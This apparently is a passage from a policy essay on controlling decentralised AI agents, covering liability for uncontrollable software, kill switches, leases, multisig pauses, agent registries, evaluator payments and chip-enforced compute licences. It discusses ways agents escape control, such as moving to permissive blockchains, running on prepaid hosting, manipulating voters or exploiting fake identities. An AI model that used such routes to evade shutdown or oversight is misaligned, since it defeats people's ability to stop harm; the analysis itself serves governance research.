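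The Dutch court answered that Pertsev had a choice earlier. Courts reason similarly about a drunk driver who could not have braked in time but could have decided not to drive. This answer is good in principle, and it fits List and Pettit's requirement of control at the time of choosing. Punishing a developer for releasing uncontrollable software can therefore be fair, but fining them for every day it keeps running is not, because nothing they do would end the fine. The daily fine would also deter nothing, since the developer can no longer decide whether the software runs.

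The answer works only if the developer could have foreseen the harm when giving up control. Tornado Cash's developers gave up control in 2020, and thieves sent it the Axie Infinity money two years later. The Dutch court relied on the claim that everyone knows criminals use such services, and on what Pertsev learned and did afterwards. Bijzonder Strafrecht's *Kritiek op vonnis in de Tornado Cash-zaak* relays a criticism that the judgment did not adequately examine what he did, what he knew about particular transactions, and when he knew it. The criticism matters because knowledge gained in 2022 can count only against what he did from then on, not against a decision taken in 2020.

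De Boer's comparison with cars also has some force. If about a tenth of the money in Tornado Cash was stolen, most of the money was not known to be stolen, and some people have serious reasons to want financial privacy. Bota Jardemalie, a human rights lawyer whom Kazakhstan pursued abroad, told the conference that tools like this let activists work under authoritarian governments. However, the court considered the design itself suspicious because it combined strong anonymity with no means of identification or control. The comparison would be closer if the car maker had designed a car without number plates, kept improving it after learning that bank robbers liked it, and told the robbers' victims that it could do nothing.

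The American case comes closer to matching blame with control. When Failla asked, the prosecutor said that creating Tornado Cash was not a crime in itself, but suggested that maintaining it could be. The prosecution stressed that Storm had deployed and updated the service and collected millions of dollars in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers were using it. He could not alter the pools, but he could have stopped doing these things. His defence replies that knowing about misuse does not prove criminal intent, and cites a recent Supreme Court ruling in favour of the internet provider Cox in a case about its customers' copying of music.

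Lawful users who had money in the pools when OFAC acted had an even better excuse than the developers. They had broken no rule when they deposited it, but the sanctions meant that withdrawing it without permission could be an offence. Similarly, a host who cannot see inside sealed hardware, or a token holder whose vote never mattered, may end up in a "moral crumple zone", blamed for something they could not control. Threatening such people may still be effective, because they have more to lose than an anonymous deployer and are easier to find. But punishing them is unfair unless they had a reasonable way to avoid it.

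Legislators can't solve the problem by excusing everyone who lacks control, because developers could then avoid punishment by giving up control. Suppose a developer will gain 100 from an illegal agent and faces a 50% chance of a penalty of 1,000. If the law punishes only people who could have stopped the agent, the developer can reduce the expected penalty from 500 to zero by destroying the control key before launch. The CFTC alleged that Ooki DAO's founders had a similar plan when they handed over their keys. The Justice Department's policy on truly decentralised software may create the same incentive, unless prosecutors treat giving up control as evidence of intent.

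The Dutch approach removes that incentive but puts honest developers at greater risk of punishment. The publisher of an open-weight model also gives up control, usually for good reasons, and can be fairly sure that somebody will misuse the model. Under a fairer rule, courts would consider what harm the developer could foresee at release, and whether there was a practical way to keep some control or add a safeguard. If there was none, they would consider whether the benefits justified releasing the software anyway. They would judge later conduct separately, by what the developer could still do.

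## Control through the infrastructure the system runs on

Developers who want to be able to stop or correct an agent have to build that ability in before they launch it. If they don't, the companies and networks the agent depends on may still be able to set conditions for using their services. If those companies and networks set none, a regulator has to interfere from outside, for example by asking internet providers to block the agent's traffic. Acting early is usually more precise, because a developer can design an off switch for a single agent, whereas a provider that blocks a server also blocks every other program on it.

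*Decentralised Governance for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nabben, Wang and Zargham, 2024) describes no1s1, a small wooden prototype of a meditation cabin from the Swiss university ETH Zurich that holds its own cryptocurrency. A visitor pays a deposit and shows a code to a camera, and the door unlocks once the blockchain confirms the payment. Nabben and colleagues call the settings through which people can change a system's rules its "governance surface". The cabin's governance surface can include its price, if the designers write a procedure for setting the price into its smart contracts. Someone with no say in that procedure could still close the cabin by covering its solar panel and waiting for the battery to run down.

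### Rules that work without punishment

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig distinguished four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which online means the software. A town that wants slower traffic can fine people for speeding, rely on neighbours' disapproval, hope that insurers charge fast drivers more, or build speed bumps.

Hu and Rong argue that, of law, norms, markets and architecture, only architecture still works directly on decentralised AI. Courts cannot find pseudonymous people spread across several countries, agents without a reputation have nothing to lose from disapproval, and markets help only if somebody has written the right incentives into the protocol. This is too strong as a general claim, because sanctions cut the number of Tornado Cash transactions by about 72% although nobody changed its contracts. The claim is more plausible for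 an agent that needs neither users nor cooperative companies.

They connect architecture with Searle's constitutive rules, which determine what counts as a move. Suppose a law says that nobody may pay an agent until someone has checked its work. A client who breaks this law has still made the payment, and the authorities have to find the client to impose a fine. If a smart contract contains the same rule, a payment without the check "reverts", which means the network's computers undo every step and the money stays where it was.

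Such a rule has to exist before the payment, so its designers must foresee the problem. Hu and Rong relate this to the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about controlling technology in 1980. A new technology is easy to change while its effects are hard to predict, but by the time people know the effects, it is hard to change. An unalterable contract is an extreme case because its designers get only one attempt.

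Hu and Rong compare these rules both to a crash barrier and to the rules of a game, and the game is the closer comparison. A crash barrier physically stops a car, whereas a chess player can still move a rook diagonally, though the opponent will not accept the move. Similarly, the blockchain's computers will not record a forbidden payment, but the agent can still do anything that does not need the record. An agent that must pay for its hosting on that blockchain could lose its hosting, while one with prepaid hosting could go on sending fraudulent emails.

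How much control a rule gives therefore depends on how badly the agent needs what the network can refuse. Hu and Rong write that rules of this kind make unauthorised action "substrate-impossible". They also cite the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who made the weaker claim that defining an official way to do something makes the alternatives less available. Schauer's description fits most existing mechanisms.

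### Fail-safes

The programmer of the invented exchange's smart contract could have added a fairly simple check that compared each price the agent signed with one from an independent oracle and reverted the swap if the customer would lose more than 1%. If the agent was taking 10% from $100,000 of trades a day, the check would have cut the losses on those trades from $10,000 to at most $1,000 a day, even if nobody ever found the deployer. The agent could still have cheated customers by up to 1%, and an oracle error might have blocked honest trades.

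An off switch is a more general safeguard, but somebody has to use it. If the person with the key dies or loses interest, the agent keeps running. With a lease, the agent stops unless somebody sends it a signed renewal, perhaps once a month. A lease also works if the host blocks outside messages, because the renewal then doesn't arrive either. However, the agent's program needs a clock that the host cannot set back, and a useful agent will stop if everyone forgets to renew it.

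Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying decentralised agents and analysed ten public talks. They report that such agents have no kill switch by default. The main appeal for the interviewees was not having to trust a person. One said that investors trust an agent that holds its own keys because no human can suddenly sell off its assets. Another said that people who deposit money with an agent want proof that nobody can hijack it.

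Hu and colleagues conclude that a kill switch defeats the purpose of such a system because it leaves a human in control. This is their own reasoning, and they do not quote anyone who refused to build a switch for that reason. The interviewees did mention practical difficulties. A developer at a decentralised cloud provider said that it was very hard to have a kill switch inside a TEE, and also hard to prove that an agent had shut down for good. A regulator would face the second difficulty even if the developer cooperated, because the developer could show that one copy had stopped but not that no other copy existed.

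Legal responsibility could discourage developers from keeping control of an agent. One interviewee said of an agent whose token their team had not launched, "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does".

Spore.fun shows that some developers do build in a switch. One interviewee said his team had added a rule that stops an agent if its token's market value falls for two weeks. However, the rule responds to market value, not harm, so a harmful agent with a popular token would keep running.

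The interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, because Hu and colleagues found many participants through referrals from earlier ones, and nearly all the participants worked on decentralised technology.

The conflict between trust and control is probably smaller than it looks. Customers mainly fear that somebody will take their money, and the power to stop an agent need not include the power to spend its funds. One interviewee suggested a group of signers who could freeze an agent or approve its upgrades. Suppose each of five signers independently has a 70% chance of responding to an emergency within an hour and a 5% chance of being corrupt. If a pause needs two signatures, there is a 97% chance that enough signers will respond within the hour, but a 2.3% chance that enough are corrupt to misuse the power. If it needs four, these chances fall to 53% and 0.003%.

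A sensible design might require two signatures for a pause and four for a payment, because a theft is harder to undo than a needless pause. Signers could still abuse a pause by betting that the agent's token will fall and then freezing the agent. The contract could limit this by ending a pause automatically after a few days unless more signers agree to extend it.

### Registries and conditional payments

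Hu and Rong's main examples of governing through a protocol are two proposed standards for Ethereum. One of them, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), specifies three public registries, which record agents' identities, feedback from their clients, and independent checks on their work. A client could consult them before hiring an unfamiliar agent. The checks might include proof from a TEE that the agent ran the expected program, which would partly solve the problem that outsiders cannot inspect sealed hardware.

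Hu and Rong say that the standard requires agents to identify themselves to take part, since an unregistered agent cannot build a reputation or be discovered through the registries. But CryptoSlate reports that the registries are application-layer contracts and do not change Ethereum's protocol. Validators would presumably still process an unregistered agent's payments. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, a developer complained that the standard is "fundamentally a registry for service endpoints", meaning the addresses where other programs can reach a service.

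Adoption has been quick, at least by the number of registrations. RNWY, a company that offers identity services for these agents, says that the registries went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026 and gained over 24,000 agents in a week. The forum post *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, which proposes an addition to the standard, reports about 200,000 agents on more than 23 blockchains and 194,000 pieces of feedback. That averages less than one piece per agent, so most agents' reputations must rest on little feedback. The standard was still a draft at the end of April 2026.

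The same post's writer has one agent on three blockchains, with a separate identity and reputation on each and nothing connecting them. The total therefore counts some agents more than once. An agent with a bad reputation on one blockchain could also start again without it on another.

The second standard concerns payment. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, describe a job with three parties: a client, a provider (which may be an agent) and an evaluator. The job goes through four stages:

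1. Open: someone has created the job but the client has not yet funded it.
2. Funded: the client has locked the payment in a smart contract.
3. Submitted: the provider has delivered the work.
4. Terminal: the job has ended because the evaluator accepted or rejected the work, the client cancelled before funding it, or time ran out.

Only the evaluator can mark a job as completed, which releases the money. According to Ethereum's standards site, the client gets a refund if the job expires. Developers can add further conditions, such as blocking funding for a job if the provider's reputation is too low.

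Hu and Rong present ERC-8183 as a response to the incapacitation gap. It lets someone withhold a payment, but the agent keeps running and can cover its running costs from savings or other income. It also mainly protects the client and the provider from each other. If a fraudster hires an agent to send deceptive emails, the evaluator's role is only to confirm that the agent sent them, and the people who receive them have no part in the arrangement.

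The standard could be more useful to a regulator if it creates parties who can be given orders. A court could order an evaluator with a name and an office not to approve payments to a particular agent. But in the discussion thread *ERC-8183*, developers welcome that the evaluator can also be a group of signers or another smart contract, and a court can't give orders to a smart contract. The client could also choose a different evaluator.

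CryptoSlate notes that ERC-8183 does not itself settle whether the evaluator can be trusted. Another post in the thread warns of disposable accounts, badly aligned incentives and collusion. Its writer's team requires evaluators to make a deposit they can lose, and chooses among them partly at random. The writer adds that the loss has to exceed the gain from corruption, and the chance of getting caught matters too. An evaluator with a $1,000 deposit and a 20% chance of losing it has an expected loss of $200, so a $300 bribe would be worth taking. A dishonest provider could easily afford that on a $5,000 job.

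People had little practical experience with ERC-8183 in the months after its publication in February 2026. It was a draft in March. One participant in the discussion thread welcomed what they believed was its first use outside testing. One development team still had its evaluator on a test network and was preparing for an outside audit.

### A signed licence to compute

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a condition that chips would enforce, which would make it much harder to ignore. The people an agent affects would regularly vote on whether it may run. If they approved, the agent's chips would receive a signed licence for a limited amount of computing. The proposal is a mathematical model, though prototypes exist for some of the hardware it needs.

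Each person gets a budget of a special voting currency and can spend it for or against the agent. The system adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the result. For supporters who contribute x₁, x₂ and so on, the total support is

S⁺ = (√x₁ + √x₂ + …)²

and the opposition, S⁻, has the same formula. In an example from Chandra and colleagues, five supporters contribute 4 each and one objector contributes 36. The objector has spent more than all the supporters together, but S⁺ is (5 × 2)², or 100, while S⁻ is only 36. The formula thus favours broad support over a few large contributions.

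It also rewards people who can invent identities. If the objector divided the 36 among nine imaginary people, S⁻ would rise to (9 × 2)², or 324, and the objector would win. Chandra and colleagues assume that something outside their system checks that every participant is a distinct human.

The agent may run if S⁺ reaches a minimum and exceeds S⁻ by a set margin. The margin can be larger for starting an agent than for keeping it running, so that small changes in opinion don't repeatedly switch it on and off. An agent with more net support gets more computing power, up to a ceiling that a separate safety assessment has set and no vote can raise.

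The licence specifies the model, the amount of computing and the period. The chip checks the signature without contacting anyone, measures the agent's computing use, and halts when the allowance runs out or the period ends. The licence works like a lease, except that the agent's developer cannot leave it out of the software. Chandra and colleagues emphasise that whoever holds the signing key is the real governing authority. The key holder could be a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives, so the system still depends on someone who can be addressed and has control.

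Their criteria exclude many agents. A suitable agent has:

- an identifiable community with the standing to authorise it;
- effects that matter but are reversible;
- effects that grow with the computing it uses;
- both supporters and opponents;
- results that somebody can verify;
- repeated periods of operation.

They rate agents that allocate a city's electricity, manage a DAO's money or run a shared laboratory as strong fits. They consider general chatbots, personal assistants, weapons and adversarial trading agents poor fits. Where harm could be catastrophic or irreversible, they think the safety ceiling should decide the matter and a vote is inappropriate.

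The invented exchange would be a poor fit because quoting false prices takes very little computing. A smaller allowance might slow an agent that writes millions of emails, but this one could still cheat just as many customers. Voting might not help its victims either. Suppose 90 experienced traders like the exchange and contribute 1 each, while ten cheated customers contribute 25 each to oppose it. Support would be 90², or 8,100, and opposition would be (10 × 5)², or 2,500, so the agent would probably keep its licence although the victims contributed nearly three times as much.

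Chandra and colleagues would partly address this by making the deployer post a bond, which would go to objectors the agent has harmed. Someone has to decide whether harm occurred, because a chip can prove which model ran and for how long but not what it did to people. They suggest that others should be able to challenge and appeal the decision. The agent might also manipulate the voters, a problem they leave open. An agent like Truth Terminal, with a large and enthusiastic audience, would be well placed to do so.

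Deployers have little reason to let outsiders halt their agents. Chandra and colleagues suggest that a law could require the system, a cooperative or DAO could choose it, or a laboratory could use a simpler version internally. They would also cap a deployer's liability at the value of the bond as long as the agent stayed within its licence. Giving up control would then expose a deployer to more liability, which reverses the incentive the interviewee described.

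An anonymous deployer could avoid licensing by using chips that do not check licences, which include nearly all those in use today. If licensing ever becomes practical, it will probably work best for operations that need many new chips.

### Intervening from outside

If neither an agent nor its infrastructure has built-in limits, a regulator can still look for suppliers that might refuse to serve the agent. Several people in *Trustless Autonomy* thought this would usually be enough. One, a developer of blockchain games, said that an agent contained entirely in smart contracts would be hard to stop without pausing the whole network, but that most current agents fail without their data feeds or API access (connections to other companies' services).

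A regulator can also protect the agent's targets, as Hugging Face did when it revoked stolen credentials. This works even if nobody finds the deployer, but every potential target has to do it.

Blocking the agent's network connections is more drastic. *Sovereign Agents* points out that internet traffic can take another route when one becomes unavailable, so a block by a single provider may achieve little. Hu and Rong also observe that changing the infrastructure may affect every agent that depends on it. Such changes are therefore powerful but hard to justify against one agent. In 2025, the research organisation RAND assessed global technical measures against an AI beyond human control, including a worldwide internet shutdown. It broadly concluded that they might fail and could do enormous damage themselves. They are irrelevant to a fraud that costs $10,000 a day and offer little reassurance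 about more serious threats.

### Moving to infrastructure without the rule

Such constraints bind only those who use the infrastructure that has them. Hu and Rong acknowledge that agents may move to more permissive blockchains, and call this "enforcement migration". Whether an agent moves depends on what it would lose. Suppose a blockchain applies the 1% price check to every exchange, which cuts the invented agent's income from $500 to $200 a day. The agent would earn more by moving to a blockchain without the check if it could keep more than 40% of its business.

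The rule may still help if the agent leaves, because the agent's victims are inexperienced customers and many of them would probably not follow it to an unfamiliar network. By contrast, an agent that steals through deceptive emails needs a blockchain only to receive and spend money, so it can use almost any network with a usable currency.

Hu and Rong reply that persuading infrastructure builders is easier than finding anonymous deployers, because there are far fewer builders. They are probably right about advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. A rule built into new chips would be hard to avoid, although old chips would remain in use for years. Their argument is less convincing for blockchains, because anyone can copy the public software and start a network without the rule. The new network would have few users at first, which would put off an exchange but not every kind of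 agent.

Since fraudsters can stay out of a voluntary registry, one full of well-behaved agents is weak evidence that it has changed anyone's behaviour.

### Orders to the builders

To control a system through its infrastructure, a regulator first has to make a demand of the people who build that infrastructure. Hu and Rong note that even Bitcoin depends on its software maintainers and on agreement among its users. The regulator therefore has to test whether the builders have the same two capacities it looks for in a deployer.

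| Builder | Whom a demand can reach | What they can change | What they may be unable to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | A few large companies | The chips they have not yet sold | Most chips already in use |
| Blockchain maintainers | Programmers in many countries, some using false names | The next version of the software | Whether validators install it |
| Compute networks | A company or a group of token holders | The conditions for new jobs | Machines that owners rent out elsewhere |
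| Evaluators | A named person or firm, or nobody if the evaluator is a program | Whether the agent gets a particular payment | The agent's other income |

The blockchain maintainers can be in the same position as Tornado Cash's developers. Everyone may know who they are, but they cannot make validators install their new version. Hu and Rong write that a governance vacuum at the level of agents does not entail one at the level of infrastructure. That is true, but the infrastructure can still have one, and this becomes more likely as the infrastructure becomes more decentralised.

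Builders may also refuse. They usually have nothing to do with the harm, and a new condition can drive away their customers. A government would then have to offer them something or threaten them. It would be relying on deterrence again, and control of the agent would depend on whether the builders complied.

### Who may write the rules

Hu and Rong cite Marco Almada, Mireille Hildebrandt and Karen Yeung as critics of "regulation by design", the practice of building legal requirements into technology. They credit these critics with the point that protocols always depend on institutions, however automatic they look. Another common objection is that when a rule makes an action fail, people cannot break it and then defend themselves in court, as they can with an unjust law. For example, a network that refuses unidentified agents might stop a fraudster's agent, but it might also stop one that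 a dissident uses to publish banned news, leaving the dissident with no act of disobedience to defend.

In ordinary law, an elected body usually stands behind a technical constraint. Building regulations require fire exits, for example, and a parliament can change them. If a handful of programmers write a protocol that governs agents around the world, the constraint may be just as effective, but no public body has approved it. Hu and Rong consider this the central ethical problem of their approach, and set four conditions for it:

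1. Legitimacy: the people who write the rules need some acceptable authority to do so. Votes by token holders are a weak source of it, because the wealthy have more votes, few people take part, and those without tokens have no say.
2. Contestability: people must be able to challenge and revise the rules, for example through an upgrade procedure or an expiry date.
3. Transparency: the people affected must be able to understand what a rule does and which values it favours. Publishing the code is not enough, since most of them cannot read it.
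4. Non-domination: nobody should have arbitrary power over others through the protocol. The idea comes from Pettit's political philosophy, in which a kind master still dominates a slave because he could choose to be cruel.

The last condition clearly applies to the compute licence. If one person held the signing key, they could shut down any licensed agent, and deployers would have to keep that person happy even if they never misused the power. Dividing the key among several people would help, as would published criteria and a right of appeal.

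The conditions can conflict with one another and with the aim of control. Making a rule unalterable protects it from being weakened by a rich token holder, but also makes its designers' mistakes permanent. A harmful agent may keep running while an appeal is heard. Hu and Rong say that no existing proposal meets all four conditions.

When a measure is reversible, holding the hearing after the intervention removes some of the conflict. Chandra and colleagues recommend that halting an agent should mean pausing it for a review with due process, rather than shutting it down immediately and permanently. If a network paused the invented exchange for a five-day hearing, an honest agent would lose $2,500 in fees, whereas letting a dishonest agent run for those five days would cost customers $50,000. Permanent measures, such as confiscating an agent's money or deleting its only copy, should wait for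 the hearing.

### Choosing between deterrence and control

The table assumes that the aim is to stop an agent or prevent its harm, not to compensate its victims.

| What is missing | What deterrence can do | What control can do | Which to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the deployer is known and can stop the agent | Give the deployer a reason to obey | The deployer switches the agent off | Both, beginning with an order to the deployer |
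| An identifiable deployer, though a known host or supplier can stop the agent | Little against the deployer, but it can persuade the host or supplier | The host switches the agent off, or the supplier refuses to serve it | Control, with a penalty if the host or supplier refuses |
| Causal control: the developer is known but cannot alter the agent | Discourage users, intermediaries and future releases | Cut off services that the agent needs, if there are any | Deterrence if the agent needs willing users, otherwise control through its suppliers |
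| Both: the deployer is unknown and nobody can stop the agent alone | Put pressure on hosts and builders of infrastructure | Coordinate a stopping set, set conditions on infrastructure and protect the targets | Control, with deterrence aimed at those who could provide it |
| Nothing yet: nobody has launched the agent | Discourage the launch, if the deployer expects to get caught | Require an off switch, a lease or a limit on what the agent can do | Both, relying mainly on control if the harm would be irreversible |
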